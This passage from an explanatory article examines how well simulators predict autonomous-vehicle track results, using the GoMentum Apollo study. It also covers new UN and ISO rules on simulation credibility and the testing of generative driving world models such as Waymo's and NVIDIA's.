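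A run passed if the centre of the car stayed more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian throughout. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, and each side is 0.95 m from it. The rule therefore requires a gap of only 0.4 m in front of the car but 1.55 m beside it, measured to the pedestrian's centre. A car can therefore fail by passing someone at a distance that many drivers would accept.

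### Seven tests chosen from 1,294

VerifAI ran 1,294 concrete scenarios, and about 26 (2%) broke the rule. Most of these failures formed a cluster in which the pedestrian started fairly early and walked only a short way before hesitating. Others occurred when the pedestrian started late, but the researchers left those out because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

With only three parameters, the researchers could choose the track tests by looking at plots. They chose two failures (F1 and F2), three passes with parameters close to those of failures (M1 to M3, for "marginal") and two passes surrounded by other passes (S1 and S2). Nobody can set the parameters exactly on the track, so a marginal test could easily fail there. The car did not necessarily pass closer to the pedestrian in a marginal test. In simulation, it stayed 5.85 m away in M3 and 5.45 m away in S1.

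The simulator already contained a digital copy of the site, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, and the dummy stood on a platform pulled by a motor. The researchers had wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support this, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand when the timer ran out. Setup took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

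They completed 23 runs. The distances in the table are the smallest between the two centres.

| Test | In simulation | On the track | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58 and 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 and 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05 and 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
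| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50 and 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 and 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Only the first run of F1 ended in a collision. The car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and finally hit it.

### How often the predictions held

Adding up the runs gives a two-by-two table.

| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 3 | 8 |
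| Passed in simulation | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

On the track, 62.5% of the predicted failures and 93.3% of the predicted passes came true. The simulator and the track agreed in 19 of 23 runs, or 83%. That is only two runs more than if the simulator had predicted a pass every time, which would have matched the track in 17 runs, or 74%.

The predictions were still better than guesses. If the simulator's results were unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six track failures would fall among the eight runs predicted to fail less than 1% of the time. But this calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, and they are repeats of only seven tests. Three tests produced at least one failure on the track, including both tests that the simulator predicted would fail. That would happen by chance one time in seven.

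With so few runs, the percentages are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 91% for the 62.5% figure and 68% to almost 100% for the 93.3% figure. A single measurement near the limit can change a percentage considerably. In the first run of F2, the car came within 2.44 m of the dummy. With another 7 cm of space, it would have passed, and only half of the predicted failures would have occurred.

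The single failure among the predicted passes matters most for safety, because a developer who relies on simulation would never look at such a case again. If one in fifteen simulated passes were really a failure, the roughly 1,268 passes in the simulator would include about 85 failures. The 26 predicted failures would include about 16 real ones, so the simulator would have found only about one in six of the real failures.

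The true share is probably much better than that, since ten of the fifteen runs came from marginal tests, which the researchers chose because they might fail. All five runs of S1 and S2 passed. But five passes in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Showing that fewer than 1% of such runs fail would take about 300 runs without a failure. That would mean 50 to 75 hours on the track for one crossing with three parameters.

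Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that they made few runs, and conclude that simulation can efficiently identify failures that also occur in the real world. Their data support using simulation to find tests worth staging on the track. A random draw from the same scenario would rarely have produced a near miss, while the two tests predicted to fail produced five failed runs in one day. The data don't support using the simulator to decide which situations are safe enough to skip.

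### Same result, different path

A simulated run and a track run can agree in their pass/fail result, or they can agree in their trajectories, with the car and the pedestrian in the same places at the same times in both runs.

A pass/fail rule has only two outcomes, so runs with different trajectories can get the same result. In S2 the simulated car stayed 5.95 m from the pedestrian and the real car, in its second run, stayed 9.00 m away. Both passed, although the distances differ by about 3 m. Near the limit, two trajectories that differ by a few centimetres can get different results. An engineer can therefore report high agreement for a poor simulator by picking tests far from the limit, but will find disagreements even for a good simulator if the tests are close to it.

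To compare trajectories fairly, the researchers first had to separate the simulator's errors from their own errors in running the track tests. If the person with the timer triggered the dummy half a second late, the track run and the simulation were different concrete scenarios. For the four track runs with accurate position logs, the researchers therefore entered the actual timings and distances from the track into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times.

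They used two measures. The Skorokhod metric gives the largest deviation between two trajectories. It counts a difference of 1 m at one point, or a delay of one second throughout, as 1. Dynamic time warping gives a deviation averaged over the whole drive, so a difference of 1 m at a single point hardly counts. The table shows three of the four runs. (The paper labels the fourth as a run of "S3", which is not among its seven tests.)

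| Track run | Largest deviation, track and simulator | Largest deviation, between simulations | Average deviation, track and simulator | Average deviation, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The first run of F1, which ended in the collision, deviated most from the simulation, even though the simulator had correctly predicted that F1 would fail.

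If the deviation were small enough, a simulated result could guarantee a pass on the track. For example, if the real car always stayed within 1 m of its simulated position and the pedestrian moved exactly as simulated, a simulated clearance 3 m above the limit would be enough. Here the largest deviations were between 5 and 11, while the best simulated clearance among the seven tests was only 3.45 m above the limit. The researchers conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

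### Where the differences came from

Some of the mismatch was present before the car moved, because Apollo would not drive from the real starting position in the simulator and the researchers had to shift that position slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modeled the slight uphill slope incorrectly. The simulated laser scanner may have returned fewer points than the real one, and artificial camera images can change what the software detects. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator, which affects its timing.

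Five simulations with identical parameters also produced different drives. The LGSVL simulator gives the same output for the same input, so the variation must have come from the driving software, Apollo, or from its connection to the simulator. A scenario whose simulations vary widely is a risky choice for a track test, because one run on the track may be a poor guide to the next. Fremont and colleagues suggest that this variation may also be a sign that the software is too sensitive.

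They then replayed the recorded data from the six failed track runs to see what Apollo had detected, predicted and planned. In four runs, planning was at fault because Apollo switched between giving way to the pedestrian and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car and decided it could safely move forward.

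On the track, F1 produced one perception failure and one planning failure from the same intended parameters. A simulated run can therefore match the track's pass/fail result without reproducing the fault. If F1 failed in simulation because of poor planning, a developer could fix the planner and see the simulated run pass, but the real car could still overlook the dummy. Comparing causes would require diagnosing the simulated failures too, and the paper diagnoses only those on the track.

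The study tested one manoeuvre at one intersection, with software from January 2019, so its percentages do not apply to current systems. Rerunning the simulator with the values measured on the track is still a good method. Waymo's check was larger, with about 70 track repetitions, but it was mainly one-sided because it only required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track.

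In 2025 Waabi, the truck developer whose researchers created GUARD, compared real drives with digital copies of them and reported its own figure of 99.7% for the simulator's realism. The meaning of such a percentage depends on how the developer calculates it. If the remaining 0.3% were the error in position as a share of the distance driven, a truck that had travelled 30 m would be 9 cm from its digital copy. That is far closer than anything in the 2020 study, but still enough to have changed the result of the first F2 run. An average over long stretches of steady motorway driving can also hide larger errors during hard braking or a swerve, which are the moments that matter in most tests. Developers who publish a realism score should also publish the largest deviation and the number of runs in which the pass/fail result changed.

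### A specification for virtual test environments

Developers have so far had a lot of freedom in deciding when a simulator is good enough. In October, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The document sets out a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving systems. It covers both closed-loop simulation and open-loop tests, in which the system's output does not affect what happens next.

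The scheme covers the environment as a whole but not the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or a car's motion. According to an abstract that ISO released while the document was still a draft, the scheme does not evaluate the driving system either. The abstract lists developers, testing organisations and regulators as the intended users, and says the methods may extend to tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to the simulator.

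In the GoMentum study, a check of the whole environment would have revealed that the simulated and real cars took different paths, but only a check of the vehicle model would have revealed that the simulated car turned too sharply on a slope. A developer needs both checks because errors in two models can cancel out in the qualification tests and add up in others. For example, if the simulated brakes are too strong and the simulated sensor detects pedestrians too late, the car may stop in the right place at 30 km/h but not at 60 km/h.

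Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, deals with the models more directly. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) has separate sections on the models of the vehicle, the target it might hit and the environment, followed by criteria for qualifying and accepting the simulation.

### The legal status of UN Regulation 185

In June 2026, the UN adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which take effect in different ways. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, under which countries approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

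Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), in which the text is still called a draft, the Secretary-General received it on 28 July and informed the member countries on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the countries object within six months of the notice, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date.

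Global Technical Regulation 26 does not take effect automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and can notify the UN if it is unable to do so. In the United States, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include advanced methods of verification and validation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the comment period is due to run until July 2027.

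### What the rules say about credibility and scenarios

rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* summarises the draft of the global regulation. Manufacturers have to describe their simulation tools, including where they apply, what they assume and what their limits and sources of uncertainty are. They have to document estimates of numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The company sells simulation software, so it has an interest in presenting the rules as a turning point. They build on earlier ones, since the United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

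Under such rules, the GoMentum team would have had to explain why the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy on the track after passing the same test in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 m. An explanation is useful, but it does not make the simulator more accurate, and a regulator still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

Regulation 185 also covers the choice of scenarios, in paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. A manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios, and show that they include normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system's own components. It must use suitable techniques to explore the parameter space. In its test plans, it must explain how the chosen scenarios reasonably cover the operational design domain and its boundaries, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to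 judge this. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the manufacturer's safety claims.

Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, concludes that a manufacturer needs a defined metric, a target and proof of having reached it. The quoted paragraphs require a metric and a target but let the manufacturer choose both. Depending on that choice, the same runs can count as complete coverage or as less than half. By contrast, Regulation 157 has a binding formula that determines which cut-in collisions a system must avoid. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the chairs of the group that drafted the new rules said at a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests.

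This flexibility is justified because a robotaxi in a city centre and a truck on a motorway need different scenarios. The drawback is that two authorities could accept very different amounts of evidence.

Much will therefore depend on the guidance for assessors, due for adoption in March 2027. One European Commission proposal for it, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number. It also removed a reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size. The GoMentum runs are a good reason to restore such methods, because the confidence interval around 14 passes out of 15 is wide enough to make the result less convincing than it looks.

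Assessors will also run their own confirmatory tests. Another Commission proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them consider the manufacturer's safety claims when choosing scenarios, and run the tests virtually if the simulation tools are suitable. But if an assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any error in it will affect both sets of results. For an independent check, the assessor should run at least some of the tests on a track, including a few that the vehicle only narrowly passed in simulation.

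A new UN working group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. The subjects under discussion include the credibility and testing rules. Britain has already pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, partly because their behaviour is hard to reproduce. Apollo, a modular system, drove differently in five identical simulations, so comparing a simulation with a single track run would be even less reliable for a system that varies more.

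## The Waymo World Model: scenarios made from prompts

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given the scene so far and the car's latest action. It replaces the hand-built 3D scenes of simulators such as CARLA and LGSVL. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar (laser-scanner) data. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. An engineer can use a short text prompt to add a tornado or a pedestrian in a T. rex costume to the road ahead.

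### From an action to the next images

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) explains how a comparable model from the chipmaker NVIDIA works. A run starts with one camera image and a prompt that describes the weather and light. The driving software plans a path, and a separate program, AlpaSim, moves the car along it and updates the positions of the other road users. The simulator then draws a diagram of the scene from each camera's viewpoint, with lines for lanes and boxes for road users. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic images that fit the prompt and the preceding frames. The driving software receives these images and plans again.

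The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, or 533 milliseconds of video. Until the next batch starts, the ego vehicle and everyone else follow the paths they have already planned. A car at 15 m/s covers 8 m in that time. If a pedestrian appears just after a batch begins, the car may react late because of the simulator's timing, even if its software is quick.

### Waymo's three controls

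Engineers can control Waymo's model through driving actions, the scene layout or language. By changing the car's actions, they can find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. The layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Engineers can use language to change the weather and the time of day, or to describe an entire scene.

According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry are trained only on the developer's own recordings. Genie 3 was trained on a much more varied set of videos, so the World Model can generate situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Further training enabled it to produce matching lidar data. But if the fleet has no lidar recording of a tornado, engineers have nothing to compare the generated data with. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the data that Waymo's sensors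 would have recorded. Waymo considers these simulations the most realistic because they start from real events.

Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures. The company told reporters that its internal benchmarks showed the highest level of realism to date, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), but outsiders cannot tell from this how often, for example, a cyclist vanishes for a few frames. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that Genie 3 can invent small details, has trouble with legible text and does not reproduce real streets exactly. Illegible text could matter in a test of whether a car obeys a temporary road sign.

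The simulator and the driving software may also have the same weaknesses. Waymo wrote in 2025 that one foundation model underlies its driving software, its simulator and the Critic that evaluates the driving. If that model represents a rare object badly, the simulator may draw it wrongly, the car may misidentify it and the Critic may miss the error. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the general problem to Axios as AI talking to AI, and asked, "Where's the ground truth?" Genie 3's broader training could reduce the risk of shared errors.

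### A prompt has no numerical scale

In a numerical sweep, an engineer who finds a pass at one value and a failure at another can test the value halfway between them, but prompts such as "heavy rain" and "very heavy rain" have no defined midpoint. Nothing guarantees that "very heavy rain" produces more rain than "heavy rain", so a pass under one and a failure under the other do not reveal a threshold. A method such as GUARD, which predicts a run's result from nearby runs, would need a measure of how similar two generated scenes are. A prompt such as "heavier rain, three cyclists" also doesn't specify where the cyclists are or how fast they ride, so two runs from the same prompt can differ more than two runs from different prompts.

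Engineers can keep numerical control of a scenario by using prompts only for its appearance. In OmniDreams, testers can represent each cyclist as a box with an exact position and path, vary these in fixed steps, and use a prompt to control the rain. Engineers can also use a language model to write an ordinary scenario. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) describes an earlier tool, LeGEND, that converts a verbal description first into a logical scenario and then into concrete ones. *PCASim* (2026) converts text into a structured script and corrects it until it passes a syntax check. Engineers can then read and change the cyclists' speeds in the script, although a script that passes the check may still describe the wrong situation.

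More prompts do not guarantee more varied scenarios. *TrafficAlign* (2026) reports that language models tend to produce similar scenarios, and uses real driving videos to train them to generate scenarios that resemble traffic in a particular region.

### Checking that the cyclists appeared

A generated scene may not contain what the tester asked for. *CtrlWAM* (2026) tested this with a model that generates driving video and accepts commands for other road users. The researchers changed one road user's commanded path, kept the rest of the input fixed, and had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash score how well the video followed the command. The average score was only 18.94%, compared with 10.07% for a version that accepted commands only for the ego vehicle. This result applies to that model, and Waymo has published no comparable figure for its own.

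Researchers often automate such checks by asking a model that reads images and text a yes-or-no question. *M4World* (2026) uses such a question to check whether a scene is sunny, and *MAD* (2026) uses one to check whether a cyclist is entering the video. The answers do not show whether there are two cyclists or three, and they can be wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated scenes contain the requested cyclist and the checking model is right 90% of the time. It accepts 180 scenes with a cyclist and 80 without one, so 31% of the accepted scenes lack the cyclist.

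Stricter control can also make a scene less realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that stronger constraints push generated scenes away from the generator's training data, and that the field lacks measures that cover both realism and how closely a scene matches the request.

### WM-Cov: requested, realised and valid conditions

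*WM-Cov*, published in August 2026, sets out a way to keep accounts for such tests. It comes from researchers at universities in China and Serbia and at the carmaker Changan. WM-Cov does not generate scenarios. It records which conditions the tester requested, which ones occurred, and which ones have at least one run that counts as evidence:

realised coverage = requested conditions that occurred / all requested conditions

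valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

Suppose a tester requests ten conditions, including cyclists at night in the rain. Eight occur in at least one run, but three of those occur only in runs with generation errors. Realised coverage is then 80% and valid coverage is 50%, whereas counting prompts would give 100%.

Each run gets one of six labels.

| Label | Meaning | Counts as evidence |
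|---|---|---|
| Valid failure | The driving system fails in a plausible, repeatable situation | Yes |
| Valid critical event | The situation is plausible and risky, but no failure is confirmed | Yes |
| Valid safe run | The situation is plausible and not critical | Yes |
| Duplicate | The run repeats a known failure pattern | Once, when counting different failures |
| Conditioning failure | The requested condition did not occur | No |
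| Artefact | An error in the generator, simulator, map or physics caused the result | No |

For example, a collision with a driver who plausibly fails to give way can be a valid failure, but an emergency stop where the simulated road breaks off is an artefact.

Testers may stop when the latest batch of runs adds little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the confidence interval around the failure probability is narrow enough. The share of artefacts must also be below a limit, and every required condition must have evidence. Testers choose the batch size and all the limits. WM-Cov can also favour risky runs when selecting which to keep. A failure probability calculated from those runs would be too high, so testers need a separate random sample to estimate it.

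### What the WM-Cov experiments measured

The first experiment used 1,219 events from TeraSim, whose traffic runs in SUMO. The researchers classified 230 as valid failures, 299 as valid critical events and 690, or 57%, as artefacts. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events.

| Selection | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 55 | 0.24 |
| Highest coverage | 17 | 58 | 0.24 |
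| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 0.23 |

WM-Cov combined many failures with broad coverage. Its zero artefacts largely follow from the design, because the selection formula penalises runs with a high artefact score and events labelled as artefacts receive high scores. Labelling the events correctly is the hard part. The pool contained 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking, and those totals match the labels exactly if every collision counted as a valid failure and every artefact was a braking event. The pool may therefore not have tested false collisions at all, which a generator would produce if it made a car appear from nowhere.

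In a check of 141 labels, the researchers agreed on every artefact. But only 41% of the exact labels matched, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates, so grouping failures is a weakness here too.

The researchers tested the stopping rule on an artificial pool of runs made to resemble a world model's output. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and selected no artefacts, while a method that chose runs only for coverage needed 109 and selected some artefacts. This version of the rule checked coverage, new kinds of failure and artefacts, but not the width of the confidence interval. Even if the 66 runs had been a random sample, a measured failure rate of 50% would have had a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

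Only the last experiment used a neural generator. DriveArena combines a traffic simulator with WorldDreamer, a network that generates the camera images. The researchers requested 360 runs using six prompts, including "rainy dusk" and "fog dawn cyclists", and two research planners, UniAD and VAD. Of these runs, 304 were complete and 56 were partial. The completion rate was 97% for 5-second runs and 72% for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 runs, UniAD never responded, so those runs provided no evidence about its driving. A further 80 requests on other routes produced 74 complete runs.

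"Realised" here means that the software recorded a complete run. The researchers did not separately check whether the images showed the fog or the cyclists, so the experiment did not measure how often a prompt produces the requested scene. None of the experiments involved a commercial driving system, and the DriveArena test was not designed to measure how safely the planners drove.

### NVIDIA's two neural simulators

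NVIDIA has compared OmniDreams with its older simulator, NuRec, which reconstructs a recorded street in 3D. NuRec's images are faithful near the recording car's path, but they blur or lose objects farther from it. OmniDreams can generate views from those positions. Both simulators ran inside AlpaSim with the same traffic and physics, so only the images differed.

Four driving policies (the networks that choose the car's path) each drove 501 scenes for 20 seconds. Their total rates of collisions and departures from the road put them in the same order in OmniDreams as in NuRec. This result doesn't fully support NVIDIA's conclusion that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for closed-loop testing. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would agree one time in 24, and three of the four were the same policy with four cameras, two cameras and one, so part of the order was predictable. The fourth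 policy was derived from OmniDreams. The test also counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path, which leaves out the larger departures for which a generative simulator is most useful. NuRec is also a simulator, so the study includes no comparison with real drives by these policies.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* also measures how image quality changes during a run, using a score that is lower when generated video is more like real video. The score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five, so failures late in a run are less trustworthy. The model generates video for four cameras at 3.5 times real time on 16 graphics processors. At that rate, generating the images for the 75,816 runs of the Mesa sweep would take about 2,900 processor-hours.

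Reconstructed scenes remain useful for comparing systems under the same rules. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a public competition, organised with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, that tests driving policies in AlpaSim on thousands of withheld scenes from ten countries. The policies should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds, more than five times as often as in the OmniDreams comparison.

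### The vehicle's fault or the generator's

Suppose a car hits a cyclist in generated rain, but stops when it gets a perfect list of objects instead of images. Its perception may have been at fault, or the generator may have failed to draw the cyclist for half a second. To tell which, the engineer has to look at the images or run a different detector on them. It also helps to generate the scene again with the same positions but different random details, because a real weakness should recur more often than a random drawing error.

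Some objects exist only in the generated images. OmniDreams can animate an animal that an engineer has added to the first frame, even if the simulator has no box for it. But *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim checks for collisions using its own geometry. If nobody adds the animal to that geometry, the car could drive through it and still pass the test.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that no driving world model did well on every measure, and that those with realistic textures often broke the laws of physics. Small errors can also grow, because each one changes the next action. *SC3-Eval* (2026) found this in tests of robot arms, where inconsistent images tended to turn one kind of failure into another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) therefore runs the same robot policy from the same starting point in a world model and in a reference environment, and compares how and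 when the policy fails. Waabi makes similar paired comparisons for its trucks. This method can be used for a cut-in, but is hardly practical for a tornado.

As the driving software improves, generation errors account for a larger share of the reported failures. Suppose the software fails in one of 10,000 runs and a generation error causes an apparent failure in one of 1,000. A million runs then contain 100 real failures and 1,000 false ones, so 91% of the reports are false. If developers halve the software's failure rate, that share rises to 95%. Waymo runs so many simulations that people could check only a tiny fraction of these reports by hand.

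False passes are harder to notice because engineers seldom review runs where nothing went wrong. For example, a generator may show a pedestrian in heavy rain more clearly than a real camera would. Testers could look for this error by generating scenes that match real recordings of rain and comparing the distances at which the software detects people in each.

The extra variety is worth having for finding faults, even if many reports are false, because an engineer can repeat a suspicious case on a track with a mannequin. It is much less useful for estimating a crash rate, because generating scenes with an elephant on the road, however many, does not show how likely a car is to meet one.
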